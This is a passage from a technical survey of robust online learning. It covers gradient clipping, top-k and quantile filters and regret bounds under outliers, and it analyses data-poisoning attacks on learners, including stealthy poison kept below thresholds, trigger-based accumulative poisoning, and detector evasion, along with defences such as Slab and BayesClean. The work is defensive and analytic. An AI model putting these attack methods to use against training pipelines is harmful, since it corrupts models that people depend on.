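A learner that skips large errors gets stuck after a real jump in the target, as it did under Tukey's loss, unless the jump is small enough for noise to bring some errors below the cutoff. With normal noise of standard deviation 1 and a cutoff of 3, about 16% of observations still get through after a jump of 4, but only about one in a trillion does after a jump of 10. *Anytime Guarantees under Heavy-Tailed Data* (Holland, 2022) uses a softer rule, which replaces any gradient too far from a fixed anchor with the anchor. The anchor is a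 robust estimate of the gradient at some reference weights. If those weights were correct before the jump, the anchor is close to zero and the rule effectively skips the gradients it rejects. Holland's guarantee assumes an unchanging target and a threshold that grows with the square root of the stream's length, so the rule rejects far fewer gradients than a tight filter would.

A learner that skips examples with large errors can still recover if it sets its threshold from all recent errors, including those it rejects. With a threshold of three times the median of the last 200 errors, it would start accepting the new observations after 101 rounds. If it records only accepted errors, the threshold never rises and the learner stays at 0. But 101 false observations in a row would also make the learner start accepting false ones. Sankararaman and Narayanaswamy show that some regret of this kind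 is unavoidable. If the last Λ observations of a noiseless stream jump from 0 to R, they may reflect a real change or corruption, and any learner has a regret of at least RΛ/2 in one of the two cases.

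## Guarantees against a limited number of arbitrary outliers

Guarantees for clipped descent usually assume something about the clean examples, such as finite variance. Van Erven and colleagues allow up to k of the T rounds to be arbitrary outliers, and they don't require the other rounds, the inliers, to follow a distribution. They do require the inliers' gradients to have length at most G, which the learner doesn't know, and the weights to stay in a region of width D.

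### Robust regret

If S is the set of inlier rounds and u is any fixed choice of weights, robust regret is

R(u, S) = Σ ℓₜ(wₜ) − Σ ℓₜ(u), with both sums over the rounds in S

Ordinary regret is a poor measure when outliers can have any size. In the earlier stream, one false observation, y = 1000, is followed by 44 zeros. A learner that predicts the true value 0 in every round has a total loss of 500,000, all from the first round, while the best fixed weight, 22.2, has a total loss of 488,889. The learner therefore has a regret of 11,111 despite making no mistakes, and this regret grows with the square of the false value. The learner's robust regret against the true value is 0, compared with about 26,300 for the unprotected learner.

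The learner never observes which rounds belong to S, so a useful guarantee must hold for every S that leaves out at most k rounds. One could run a separate learner for each possible S and combine their predictions, but with T = 10,000 and k = 100 there are more than 10²⁴⁰ such sets. Van Erven and colleagues point out that the known ways of combining learners also require a bound on the losses that is known in advance. Even with such a bound, the combination would add regret of order √(kT log(T/k)), about 2,100 here. The method of Van Erven and colleagues adds regret of order k, or 100.

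### The top-k filter

The method places a filter in front of an ordinary online learner. The filter keeps a list of the k + 1 largest gradient lengths so far, including those from skipped rounds, and the list starts with zeros. When a gradient arrives, the filter updates the list, then skips the round if the gradient is more than twice as long as the smallest entry. A skipped round leaves the learner unchanged, so the outlier can't shrink the step size of a method that adds up past gradients.

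With k = 1, the list has two entries. Suppose the gradient lengths are 1, 2, 1, 50 and 3, and a second 50 follows.

| Round | Length | List after the update | Limit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0 | skip |
| 2 | 2 | 1, 2 | 2 | pass |
| 3 | 1 | 1, 2 | 2 | pass |
| 4 | 50 | 2, 50 | 4 | skip |
| 5 | 3 | 3, 50 | 6 | pass |
| 6 | 50 | 50, 50 | 100 | pass |

The filter skips round 1 only because the list still contains a zero. In general, it skips every nonzero gradient until it has received k + 1 of them. From then on, the k outliers cannot fill all k + 1 places in the list, so the smallest entry is at most G and no gradient longer than 2G can pass.

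This reasoning fails in round 6, because the stream now has two outliers and k is 1. The second gradient of length 50 passes at full length, and so will every later gradient of length up to 100. The guarantee still holds, but S can leave out only one of the two gradients of length 50, so G rises from 3 to 50 and the bound becomes about 17 times larger.

The filter also skips some inliers, and the factor of 2 limits how much loss this causes. Consider skipped inliers with lengths between G/2 and G. Each one enters the list, so after k + 1 of them the smallest entry exceeds G/2, the limit exceeds G, and the filter never skips an inlier again. By the same argument, it skips at most k + 1 inliers with lengths between G/4 and G/2, and so on down. The lengths of all skipped inliers therefore add up to at most

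(k + 1) G (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 2(k + 1)G

A round with a gradient of length g adds at most Dg to the regret, so skipped inliers add at most 2DG(k + 1) in total, however long the stream is. Without the factor of 2 in the filter's threshold, gradients of length 1, 1.001, 1.002 and so on would each exceed the smallest entry, and the filter would skip all of them.

The filter can also cope with one real change. In the earlier example of a jump from 0 to 10, a filter with k = 20 skips 20 observations and accepts the next. With a step size of 0.1, the learner then needs 22 updates to come within 1 of the new value, which makes 42 rounds in total. A burst of 20 false observations would not move it at all. Clipping at c = 2 took 47 rounds and let such a burst move the learner by 4. But entries in the filter's list never expire. After the first jump or burst, the list is nearly or completely full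 of tens, so a second burst of 20 false observations will move the learner almost as far as if it had no filter.

### How large the bounds are

For general convex losses, van Erven and colleagues combine the filter with online gradient descent. The step size is D divided by the square root of twice the sum of squared gradient lengths, counting only the gradients that pass. The robust regret is then at most

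2DG(√T + 2k + √k + 2)

An inlier round adds at most DG to the regret, which gives a worst case for comparison. For T = 10,000, the bound is as follows.

| Outliers k | Bound | Share of the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 204 DG | 2% |
| 100 | 624 DG | 6% |
| 1000 | 4,267 DG | 47% |

With about 1,940 outliers, or 19% of the stream, the bound reaches the worst case, so it guarantees nothing. The number of outliers can grow in proportion to √T without changing the rate at which regret grows.

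If every loss has curvature of at least m in all directions (a strongly convex loss), a step size of 1/(mt) gives the bound

(2G²/m)(ln T + 1) + (5H²/2m)(k + 1)

Here H is 2G plus the length of the longest gradient at the comparison weights u, taken over rounds where the learner's own gradient had length at most 2G. Without outliers, regret on such losses grows only like log T, but a few outliers are enough to remove this advantage. Suppose H = 3G and G = mD, as can happen with the squared loss. For T = 10,000, the first term is 20 DG and each outlier adds 22.5 DG. With ten or more outliers, the bound for general convex losses is smaller, so the extra curvature no longer improves the guarantee.

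### Why some error always remains

No learner can avoid robust regret proportional to k. To prove this, van Erven and colleagues consider a single weight between −D/2 and D/2 and linear losses whose gradients are G or −G, where a fair coin decides each sign. The learner cannot predict the signs, so its expected loss is zero whatever weights it chooses. The adversary then tosses another coin to pick a sign and declares every round with that sign among the first k to be an outlier. About k/2 of these rounds remain, and their gradients all have the same sign. The best fixed weight is at one end of the interval and has loss −DG/2 in each of them, so the expected robust regret is at least DGk/4.

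The upper bound grows by about 4DG per outlier, 16 times as fast as the lower bound. The lower bound holds even when all the data come from one distribution, as they do in its proof. The outliers in that proof have exactly the same length as the inliers, so no rule based on length could find them. A similar construction for strongly convex losses gives a lower bound of G²k/(16m), although its first k rounds follow a different distribution from the rest.

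When a fixed share of the data is bad, k grows in proportion to T and the average robust regret does not tend to zero. Van Erven and colleagues analyze this case under Huber's contamination model, setting k slightly above εT to allow for chance. With high probability, the learner's weights, averaged over all rounds, have an excess expected loss on clean data of at most 12DGε plus terms that shrink like 1/√T. For ε = 0.01 and a failure rate of 5%, this bound is 0.43DG after 10,000 rounds and 0.15DG after a million, and it never falls below 0.12DG.

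Some error of order DGε must remain because two different clean distributions can produce the same stream. Let the loss be ξw, with w between −1 and 1, and let ξ equal 1 in 10% of rounds, −1 in another 10%, and 0 in the rest. If the 1s are contamination, the clean values are never positive and the best weight is 1. If the −1s are contamination, the best weight is −1. The learner cannot tell which is true, however long the stream runs. The safest weight is 0, where the excess expected loss is 0.11 in both cases. For a general contamination fraction ε, this excess is DGε/(2(1 − ε)). Van Erven and colleagues state DGε, which is about twice the correct value for small ε but has the right order of magnitude.

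### Outliers defined by a quantile

A learner can tolerate a constant share of outliers if their gradients differ in length from those of inliers and past lengths reliably predict future ones. Van Erven and colleagues' second filter relies on both conditions. It takes a number p, say 0.9, and treats any gradient longer than G_p as an outlier, where G_p is the length that 90% of gradients don't exceed. All the gradients, including outliers, must come independently from one distribution and must not depend on the learner's weights.

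The filter estimates G_p from the lengths of all earlier gradients, including the ones it skipped. It lowers the estimate by a safety margin, because a single enormous gradient could ruin the learner for the rest of the stream. With p = 0.9 and T = 10,000, it skips roughly the first 14 rounds. After 100 rounds it accepts gradients up to about the 0.66 quantile of past lengths, and this limit rises to about the 0.88 quantile by the end.

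The margin makes the filter skip some inliers, but their share shrinks roughly like 1/√t, so their number grows only like √T, apart from a logarithm. In expectation, the robust regret is at most the learner's ordinary regret over pT rounds with gradients no longer than G_p, plus

DG_p ( 4√(2p(1 − p) T ln T) + (13/3)(ln T)² + 3 )

With online gradient descent and 10% outliers, the total is about 0.11 DG_p per round for T = 10,000 and 0.009 DG_p per round for T = 1,000,000. The top-k bound with k = T/10 stays at about 0.4 DG per round for any T.

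The quantile filter's assumptions rule out the construction behind the lower bound, because the adversary cannot label gradients of ordinary length as outliers or hold back its outliers until a vulnerable moment. The filter therefore suits sensor faults and heavy tails, but a poisoner who chooses when to send examples violates those assumptions.

The filter also adapts slowly when the stream changes. Suppose the normal gradient length is 1 for 10,000 rounds and then rises to 10. Even without the safety margin, a filter with p = 0.9 rejects the new gradients until they make up a tenth of all gradients so far, which takes more than 1,100 rounds.

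Leaving out long gradients can also bias the result, since some of them may be genuine. Van Erven and colleagues address this for logistic regression with one heavy-tailed input, where the expected squared gradient is infinite. They set p to 1 − 1/√T, where T is the length of the stream, so the filter ignores a smaller share of the data in longer streams. The average weights then approach the best ones for the whole distribution as T grows. If the chance of an input larger than x falls like x^(−1.5), the error falls like T^(−1/6), so a million rounds reduce it only about tenfold.

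That example uses a version of the filter that measures the length of each input instead of the length of the gradient. Only the inputs need to come from one distribution, and the labels can be arbitrary, even chosen by an adversary. But an example with an ordinary input and a false label counts as an inlier, so robust regret also measures how well the learner fits that false label.

Merad and Gaïffas's quantile clipping also tolerates a constant fraction η of corrupted gradients at random positions. Unlike van Erven and colleagues' quantile filter, it allows these gradients to depend on the learner's current weights.

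The largest corrupted fraction η allowed depends on the problem. With clipping at the 1 − η quantile, the condition on η permits up to 38% corruption when the learner estimates a mean. If the loss curves ten times as much in one direction as in another, the limit falls to about 8%, even when the noise does not grow with distance from the solution. The remaining error depends on the tails of the clean data. In linear regression, it is proportional to √η if the data have four finite moments and to η^(3/4) if they have eight. With 1% corruption, these factors are 0.1 and about 0.03.

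### Weights that can grow without limit

All of van Erven and colleagues' bounds contain the width D, and Zhang and Cutkosky show that removing the limit on the weights makes corruption much more dangerous.

Many learners designed for weights of unlimited size reach distant targets by betting. The learner starts with a small amount of wealth, and its weight in each round is a fraction of its current wealth. It wins the bet, and its wealth grows, when the next gradient pushes the weight further in the same direction. Otherwise, its wealth shrinks. A learner that always bets half its wealth multiplies it by 1.5 with each win, so 20 wins in a row multiply it by more than 3,300.

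Corrupted gradients can produce such a run of false wins. In Zhang and Cutkosky's 400-round simulation of a standard learner called the KT-bettor, the 20 reversed gradients came in rounds 300 to 319. Once the weight is above the target of 1, each reversed gradient pushes it up by more than the one before. The 299 correct gradients beforehand did not protect the learner. The problem grew worse in longer streams with more reversals, up to 70 in 4,900 rounds. Had the learner been confined to a region of width D, 20 reversed gradients could have added at most 40DG to the regret, because each differs from the true gradient by at most 2G.

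Unlike van Erven and colleagues, Zhang and Cutkosky count every round in the regret, including the corrupted ones. They compute it from the true gradients, whose norms never exceed G, and the corruption changes only the gradients the learner receives.

When G is known, the first part of the remedy is to clip every observed gradient at G. Clipping leaves correct gradients unchanged and never moves a corrupted gradient further from the true one. But a corrupted gradient can still point the wrong way after clipping, and the resulting loss is proportional to the size of the weights. Corruption can therefore add a total loss of about kG times the largest weight the learner ever reaches.

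The second part is a penalty on large weights, added to the loss in every round, that offsets the effect of the corruption. Like Huber's loss, it is curved for small weights and grows linearly beyond a certain size. The penalty has to be large when the learner's weights grow very large, but small for any fixed weights u that the learner might need to reach. An ordinary penalty can't do both, so Zhang and Cutkosky make theirs depend on the sizes of past weights. When the weights reach a new maximum length M, the penalty is about kGM. With T = 10,000, it is less than 0.2% of that in a round where the length is only M/2. Over the whole stream, the penalties on the learner's own weights add up to at least about kG times the largest length, which is enough to offset the corruption. The penalties on fixed weights u add up to about kG‖u‖, ignoring logarithmic factors.

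The resulting regret is at most of order

‖u‖ G (√T + k)

again without logarithms, plus a small constant. This has the same form as the bound for a bounded region, with D replaced by the distance of u from zero. If zero weights represent a safe default, the learner never does much worse than the default, even when k is large. Zhang and Cutkosky also prove a matching lower bound, in which the adversary simply replaces k true gradients with zeros. The learner then has no suspicious gradient to clip.

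The omitted logarithms are large. With T = 10,000, k = 100, and both ‖u‖ and the starting stake equal to 1, the paper's formula gives a total penalty of up to about 1,200 kG‖u‖. That is 12 times the largest possible regret of a learner that stays at zero. If k is √T, the guarantee becomes better than that of staying at zero only after about 100 million rounds. The simulation shows how an unprotected learner fails, so it does not show how much better the remedy performs than its bound.

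### When the gradient limit is unknown

A learner that doesn't know G has to choose a clipping threshold using gradients that may be corrupt. It can't rely on the longest gradient so far, because one outlier can make that very large. Zhang and Cutkosky start with a low threshold and double it only after k + 1 gradients have exceeded it. At most k observed gradients can be longer than 2G, so the threshold never rises above 4G unless it started higher.

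With the earlier lengths 1, 2, 1, 50, 3 and 50, k = 1 and a starting threshold of 1, the first 50 is the second gradient to exceed the threshold, so the threshold doubles to 2. The 3 and the second 50 both exceed 2, so it doubles again to 4. The learner receives the second 50 as a gradient of length 2, the threshold before that doubling, whereas the top-k filter passed it at full length. This rule needs only a counter and a threshold, while the top-k filter stores k + 1 lengths. It can still fail if k is too low. With k = 1, an attacker who sends 20 huge gradients raises the threshold from 1 to 1,024.

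A low threshold also shortens some correct gradients, and the right strength for the penalty on the weights is no longer known. Zhang and Cutkosky therefore add a penalty proportional to ‖w‖², which eventually exceeds kG‖w‖ whatever G is. Applying it at full strength in every round would add about T‖u‖² to the regret, so they use it only when the threshold doubles or the weights exceed a limit that doubles in a similar way. The extra regret is of order (‖u‖² + G²)k. Apart from constants, this is no worse than the regret that corruption adds when G is known if ‖u‖ and G are both 1, but it is about a hundred times as large if ‖u‖ = 100 and G = 1. It is not known whether the factor of k is necessary.

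Learning is easier with only random noise. In that setting, Aggarwal's learner for drifting targets needs neither G nor the noise level.

### What happens when the settings are wrong

Each method needs some information in advance, and the consequences of a wrong value differ.

| Method | Needs | If the value is too low | If the value is too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k filter | k | outliers pass at full length | longer initial delay, more outliers of up to 2G pass |
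| Quantile filter | p | skips useful examples | accepts some outliers |
| Clipping and penalty, G known | k and G | penalty too weak, or correct gradients clipped | regret bound grows in proportion |
| Clipping and penalty, G unknown | k | threshold rises too easily | correct gradients stay clipped for longer |

If G is too low, each correct gradient that the learner clips counts as a corrupted one. If 1% of the gradients in 10,000 rounds are correct but longer than G, they use up 100 of the k corruptions that the guarantee allows.

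Setting p too high can do more harm than setting it too low. Suppose that 10% of gradients are sensor faults of length 1000 and the rest have lengths up to 1. With p = 0.85, the filter ignores some correct gradients. With p = 0.95, it accepts gradients of length 1000, so G_p and the regret bound are a thousand times larger.

Van Erven and colleagues' filters also need to be given the permitted region. If the region is too small to contain the right weights, the learner can have low robust regret and still predict badly, because regret compares it only with weights inside the region. A region ten times too wide makes the bounds for general convex losses ten times larger. The quantile filter and Zhang and Cutkosky's method with a known G also use T in their settings. If T is unknown, the quantile filter can use the same doubling guesses as clipped descent.

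### Learning without knowing k

Barik, Krishna and Tan (2024), in *LEARN*, remove the need to know k by changing the loss. If f is the original loss, which must be strongly convex, their learner uses

−a log(exp(−f/a) + b)

where a and b are positive constants. This multiplies the gradient by the truncation factor exp(−f/a)/(b + exp(−f/a)). With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the factor is 0.91 when the loss is 0, 0.79 when it is 1, 0.06 when it is 5 and 0.0005 when it is 10. The pull of large errors therefore returns to zero, as with the Welsch loss.

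When the weights are restricted to a bounded region, the regret on inlier rounds is of order √(VT) + k, where V is the total distance that the best weights move during the stream. The later version, *Dynamic Regret in Outlier-Oblivious Online Optimization using Nonconvex Robust Losses* (Barik, Krishna and Tan, 2026), states that this bound matches the existing lower bound, and that the bound for unbounded weights is the best possible up to logarithms. The algorithm in the 2024 version handles unbounded weights by running many copies of the learner with different step sizes and regions, and can need tens of thousands of copies for 10,000 rounds.

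The learner needs other information in place of k. The whole bound is multiplied by 1 + b exp(B/a), where B is the learner's largest loss on an inlier round. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, this factor is about 2,200 for B = 10. For a jump from 0 to 10 under the loss (w − y)²/2, B is 50 and the factor is about 5 × 10²⁰. The guarantee is then useless, and in practice the learner would be stuck at 0. A larger a reduces this factor but increases others. If the weights are unbounded, B depends on how far the learner's weights have strayed, which is partly what a guarantee against outliers should control. The bound also assumes a limit on how fast gradients grow with distance in every round, including corrupted ones, so a false input of 1000 can increase the bound enormously.

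Barik and colleagues compared their learner with plain gradient descent and two top-k filters, one given the true number of outliers, k, and the other given 0.75k. The tasks were regression with 100 weights over 100,000 rounds and classification over 10,000 rounds. Without outliers, their learner had much higher regret than the others because it started cautiously. As outliers became more common, its regret stayed about the same until k reached T^(2/3), or roughly 2,150 rounds in the regression task, while the other methods got worse. When a quarter of all rounds were corrupt, every method's regret grew steadily.

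These tests did not include enormous outliers. The corrupted answers in the regression task were random numbers between 0 and 1, while the clean answers had a standard deviation of about 1. That probably explains why even the filter with the correct k did badly. Gradients are long at the start, when predictions are poor, and the filter keeps them in its list. Later, when the learner's errors on clean examples are tiny, a corrupted answer of ordinary size produces a gradient that is long compared with the clean ones but not compared with those in the list.

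A learner can avoid such outdated comparisons by evaluating several examples at its current weights. Haddock and colleagues take a random sample from a fixed dataset, keep the examples with the lowest losses, and update on one of these chosen at random. Their main guarantee requires a sample more than twice as large as the number of corrupted examples in the whole dataset, so 100 corrupted examples require more than 200 loss evaluations per update. It also assumes that the right weights give every clean example a loss of zero. A second analysis covers smaller samples, which can lead to an update on an outlier.

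A learner could use the same rule within each batch of a stream, although the proof doesn't cover that case. In Haddock and colleagues' experiments, the strictest version of the rule, which always chooses the example with the smallest loss, often stalled the learner because it kept selecting examples that the learner already fitted almost perfectly. Keeping a share of the sample close to the true share of clean data often worked best, so a good estimate of how much data is bad still helps.

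## Attackers who keep poisoned examples below the threshold

Truncation depends on an example's size, so an attacker who knows the threshold can stay below it. Only the limit on each step then protects the learner. With a step size of 0.01 and a clipping threshold of 1, no example can move the weights by more than 0.01, so a shift of 5 takes at least 500 poisoned examples. Without clipping, a single observation of 500 would be enough. The limit depends only on the step size and the clipping threshold, so it holds whatever the attacker knows.

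An attacker can use the whole limit without sending anything extreme. If the learner estimates a single value, an observation 1 unit above the current weight moves the weight as far as the threshold allows. The poisoned observations rise with the weight, from 1 to about 6, but each has an error of only 1 when it arrives.

### How clean examples push back

The figure of 500 assumes that the poisoned examples arrive one after another. Clean examples in between pull the weight w back, and it settles where the two pulls balance, as it did under Huber's loss. With clean observations at 0, a threshold of 1 and a share ε of poisoned examples, this happens where

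(1 − ε) w = ε

If 10% of the examples are poisoned, w ends at 0.11, and if a third are, it ends at 0.5. It keeps rising only if most of the stream is poisoned. Even when 60% is poisoned, moving w by 5 takes about 2,270 rounds and 1,360 poisoned examples.

The step size does not appear in the equation, so a smaller one slows the attack but leaves the final shift at 0.11. A lower threshold c reduces the shift to cε/(1 − ε), but it also increases bias and slows learning, as described earlier.

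Clean examples can counteract poisoned ones only if they carry information about the weight under attack. Suppose a word occurs in one of every thousand clean messages that a spam filter receives, and an attacker who controls 1% of the stream puts it in every poisoned message. About ten of every eleven messages with that word are then poisoned, so the attacker supplies most of the examples that affect the word's weight.

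### A limit on input length is not enough

Wang and colleagues analyse this kind of attack on logistic regression, which separates two classes labelled 1 and −1. The gradient of the logistic loss is −yx/(1 + exp(y⟨w, x⟩)), so it is never longer than the input x. A filter that rejects inputs longer than R therefore limits the length of every update to ηR, much as clipping does.

They prove that their semi-online attacker, who knows the whole stream, can still steer the weights arbitrarily close to any target. The number of poisoned examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the desired accuracy, because each example can remove at least a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to the target.

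That fraction depends on the step size and on R, so the result is consistent with the step limit. For example, if the clean weights have length 1 and the target is their exact reverse, the distance between them is 2. With a step size of 0.01 and R = 1, getting within 0.1 of the target takes at least 190 poisoned examples by the step limit, and at most about 1,590 by the formula in the proof. Getting within 0.01 takes at most another 1,220. When R is small, halving it roughly doubles the number of poisoned examples needed, but a very small R also rejects most clean examples.

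### Filters that restrict direction

Under the logistic loss, every example moves the weights some distance in the direction yx, so accepted examples can move the weights only by a sum of positive multiples of their yx vectors. Wang and colleagues prove that if every accepted yx lies in a convex region containing no point in the direction of the target, an attacker cannot reach that target with any number of poisoned examples. If the filter accepts arbitrarily short examples pointing towards the target, the attack is again fast.

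Between these two cases, the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs can depend heavily on which inputs the filter accepts. In one of the paper's examples, an attacker wants to move a single weight from 0.5 to 1. One poisoned example is enough if the filter accepts any input up to 10. If it accepts only inputs of exactly 10, the attacker needs at least 8, and if it accepts only inputs of exactly 20, the attacker needs at least 551. Larger inputs move the weight less here because the gradient of the logistic loss is close to zero on examples that the model already classifies correctly and with confidence.

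One way to restrict direction is to let the attacker supply only inputs, while a human or trusted program assigns the labels. Two other filters use the centroid of each class, which is the average of its inputs. The distance-to-centroid filter rejects an example that lies too far from the centroid of its labelled class. The Slab filter measures this distance only along the line between the two centroids, so it accepts any input that lies between two parallel planes and is within the limit on input length.

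A calculation with 100 inputs shows why the Slab filter can be much stronger than the distance-to-centroid filter. Suppose the centroids lie at 2 and −2 on the first input and at 0 on all others, and each input varies around its centroid with standard deviation 1. The correct classifier has a positive first weight, which the attacker wants to make negative. A Slab filter that accepts examples within 2 units of their centroid on the first input keeps 95% of the clean ones. Every example it accepts either raises the first weight or leaves it unchanged, so the attack cannot succeed. To give the same protection, the distance-to-centroid filter would need to limit the total distance to 2. This would reject almost all clean examples, which typically lie about 10 units from their centroid because small deviations on 100 inputs add up.

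The Slab guarantee rules out only particular targets, so the attacker may still be able to reach other harmful weights. If the attacker raised one of the other 99 weights to 5 while the first stayed at 1, the classifier would mislabel 35% of clean examples instead of 2%.

Both filters also depend on clean initial data. Wang and colleagues compute the centroids from a separate set that the attacker may know but cannot change. If 20% of the positive examples in that set were false and had a first input of −10, the positive centroid would move from 2 to −0.4, which is on the wrong side. A fixed set also becomes outdated when the clean data change.

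### Easy problems resist poisoning

The attacks above target the final model. An attacker who wants errors throughout the stream must also counteract what the learner learns from clean examples. Wang and colleagues compare two extreme cases, both with a step size of 1, an input limit of 1 and one poisoned example for every ten clean ones. In the first, the only input is 1 or −1 and the label is its sign. The attacker can then cause errors on at most 10% of the clean examples. The second has 10,000 inputs, and each clean example gives information about only one of them, so it corrects one weight, while a poisoned example can damage many at once. In this case the attacker can, with probability above 99%, make the learner misclassify at least half of the first million clean examples.

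They also tested the filters on breast cancer records with 9 inputs, film reviews with 100, and two image datasets with 784. For attacks on the final model, they placed all the poison at the end of the stream:

| Dataset | Clean examples | Poisoned examples | Poisoned share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 400 | 80 | 17% |
| Film reviews | 10,000 | 200 | 2% |
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 8,000 | 100 | 1.2% |
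| Bags and sandals | 8,000 | 100 | 1.2% |

The attacker's target was the exact reverse of the clean model. When the filters were loose, the attacks usually turned the weights almost completely towards it. The limit on input length was the weakest defence. The Slab filter could block the attacks while keeping 70% to 80% of clean examples. Raising the step size from 0.05 or 0.01 to 1 let attacks succeed under some tighter filters, but not where the target is theoretically unreachable.

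The tests over the whole stream ran for 400 or 1,000 rounds, with 10% of the examples poisoned at random positions. The Slab filter was the most effective on every dataset and kept errors low even when 20% of the examples were poisoned. Error rates were lowest on breast cancer, the easiest problem, and highest on film reviews, where under weak defences the attack caused more errors on clean examples than there were poisoned examples. Filters that kept 70% or 90% of the clean examples usually worked best, because stricter ones slowed learning.

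### Damage that appears in a single update

Someone monitoring a model's accuracy might notice a steady attack and stop training. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that delays the visible damage. Many poisoned updates first make the model unusually sensitive to one later batch, called the trigger, while accuracy stays nearly normal. A single update on the trigger then does most of the harm. The attacker must know the model's state at every step and influence many consecutive batches.

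They first trained image classifiers on clean data and then simulated online learning on CIFAR-10, with an attacker who could make only small changes to the images. Accuracy before the attack was 83.4%. A poisoned trigger alone reduced it by at most 2.9 percentage points. After the preparatory updates, the trigger caused a drop of up to 12.0 points, from 81.3% to 69.4%. That variant also changed the learner's momentum setting, which an attacker who supplies only data could not do. Without this change, the largest drop was 11.0 points. In a separate comparison, the drop was 12.0 points when the attacker altered all of each batch and 6.2 points when the attacker altered 10% of it.

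The attacker had more power in the clipping tests, altering the gradients directly. These tests simulated federated learning, in which many devices send gradients to a central server. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy after the damaging update. In the last column, the trigger was a clean batch, so inspecting the batch would have revealed nothing.

| Clipping threshold | One strongly poisoned batch | Clean trigger after 1,000 prepared updates |
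|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 21.7% |
| 10 | 72.1% | 27.7% |
| 1 | 83.1% | 69.5% |
| 0.1 | 83.7% | 81.0% |

With a threshold of 10, accuracy was still 82.1% just before the trigger. Thresholds of 1 and 0.1 helped a great deal, but Pang and colleagues also found that clipping slowed training. Clipping was much less effective against damage built up over many updates than against one bad batch. When they limited the largest coordinate of the gradient to 0.1 on MNIST, one strongly poisoned batch left accuracy at 98.3%, while 200 prepared updates and a trigger reduced it to 51.3%.

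They also ran four anomaly detectors on the poisoned images from the online simulation. The detectors rated the images from the preparatory stage as less unusual than those from an ordinary poisoning attack.

*Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) proposes a defence that compares the current model with an older stored copy. The attacker designs the poisoned images for the current model, so the two models' outputs tend to differ more on them than on clean images. When the difference exceeds a threshold, the method alters the image to undo the suspected change and then trains on the result.

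Accuracy on CIFAR-10 started at 86.3%, and the attack triggered once the training loss passed a set level.

| Defence | Before trigger | After trigger | After 100 clean batches, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7% | 50.4% | 84.4% |
| Gradient clipping | 79.7% | 75.1% | 86.2% |
| Correcting every image | 80.1% | 75.3% | 77.2% |
| Correcting suspicious images | 81.2% | 77.3% | 84.7% |

The new method finished 2.2 points above clipping, a modest gain for the extra work. It requires storing a second model, running it on every example, sometimes correcting an image in several steps, and setting the threshold from clean data. Its advantage over correcting every image is clearest on clean data, where that approach lost about seven points. Zhu and colleagues also tested an attacker trying to keep the disagreement small. Against an undefended learner, this restriction reduced the drop at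 the trigger from 30.0 points to 5.4, so the attack would have lost most of its effect by evading the detector.

### Poison that looks like ordinary noise

In regression, an attacker can hide poisoned examples even more simply, by choosing answers whose errors fall within the normal range. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that balance damage against the risk of detection. The attacker knows the training data and the model, but not the defence. The paper tests Huber's loss, Sever and TRIM, which repeatedly refits the model to the examples with the smallest losses, on fixed datasets about loans, heart disease, house prices and energy use.

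When the attack prioritised stealth, most defences gave larger test errors than no defence. Huber's loss performed poorly on every dataset except energy use. Even against the most aggressive attacks, some defences helped only when less than about 15% of the data was poisoned.

A defence can make the estimate worse. In this example, the clean observations follow a standard normal distribution, and the poisoned 20% all sit exactly one standard deviation above its mean. With unlimited data, the estimates are as follows.

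| Estimate | Shift from the true value |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.20 |
| Huber's loss | 0.23 |
| Tukey's loss | 0.24 |
| Discarding the 20% with the largest errors and refitting until stable | 0.44 |

The poisoned examples have small errors, so they keep all or nearly all of their influence on the estimate. The robust methods weaken or discard clean observations in the tails, including many on the low side that would have pulled the estimate back. Even when given the exact share of poisoned examples, the last method removes only clean data.

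BayesClean, a defence by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, fits a Bayesian linear regression that estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. It rejects examples whose answers lie too far from the prediction relative to that uncertainty. When the poisoned data don't fit the clean pattern, the estimated uncertainty grows and the method discards examples less readily. In a synthetic test, TRIM began to fail at about 24% poison even though it was given the number of poisoned examples, while BayesClean still worked at 30%. On the real datasets, BayesClean beat most other defences once the poisoned share exceeded 20% to 30%. It needs neither the poisoned share nor a trusted dataset, but it does need stored data and a computationally heavy matrix decomposition. These tests shuffled the data to rule out drift, so they don't show how the method would perform on a changing stream.

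Hu and Duan reach a similar limit for models that learn from one dataset after another, fitting each new one while penalising movement away from the previous weights. If an attacker shifts a fixed share of the datasets in a consistent direction, no such learner can guarantee convergence to the right answer in every problem, even if the size of the poison is bounded and the clean datasets all come from one distribution. A consistent shift can look exactly like a real change, much as in the lower bounds on regret.

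They do prove convergence when the number of poisoned datasets stays fixed as the sequence grows. Their defence compares the two most recent updates in a way that cancels the influence of everything before them. Without this step, the learner couldn't tell whether a large update came from an attack or from a clean dataset correcting an earlier attack. The comparison produces a score, and the learner discards both updates if the score is unusually high. Any poison that stays below the theoretical threshold is too weak to prevent convergence. The proof covers linear regression with poisoned labels, and the bound on the excess risk grows with the square of the number of poisoned datasets.

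The check detected every attack in tests on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 in which 10 of 100 datasets were poisoned. On CIFAR-100, accuracy stayed close to its level without an attack. The exact method stores about three million numbers for a model with 1,000 weights, but an approximation reduces this to a multiple of the number of weights.

### Checking an example's effect on trusted data

A learner with some trusted data can judge an example by its effect on the trusted loss instead of by the size of its gradient. If g is the example's gradient and G is the gradient of the average loss on the trusted data, an update with step size η changes the trusted loss by about −η⟨g, G⟩. A negative ⟨g, G⟩ means that the update makes predictions on the trusted data worse. The learner can therefore accept one gradient and reject another of the same length, which clipping can't do because it uses only the length.

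DUTI, one of the defences in Carnerero-Cano and colleagues' experiments, applies this idea to fixed datasets by looking for the examples that most influence the error on a small trusted set. It performed well overall but poorly on the house-price data. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Abstract Gradient Training* that influence estimates rely on a linear approximation, which can be inaccurate for non-convex models.

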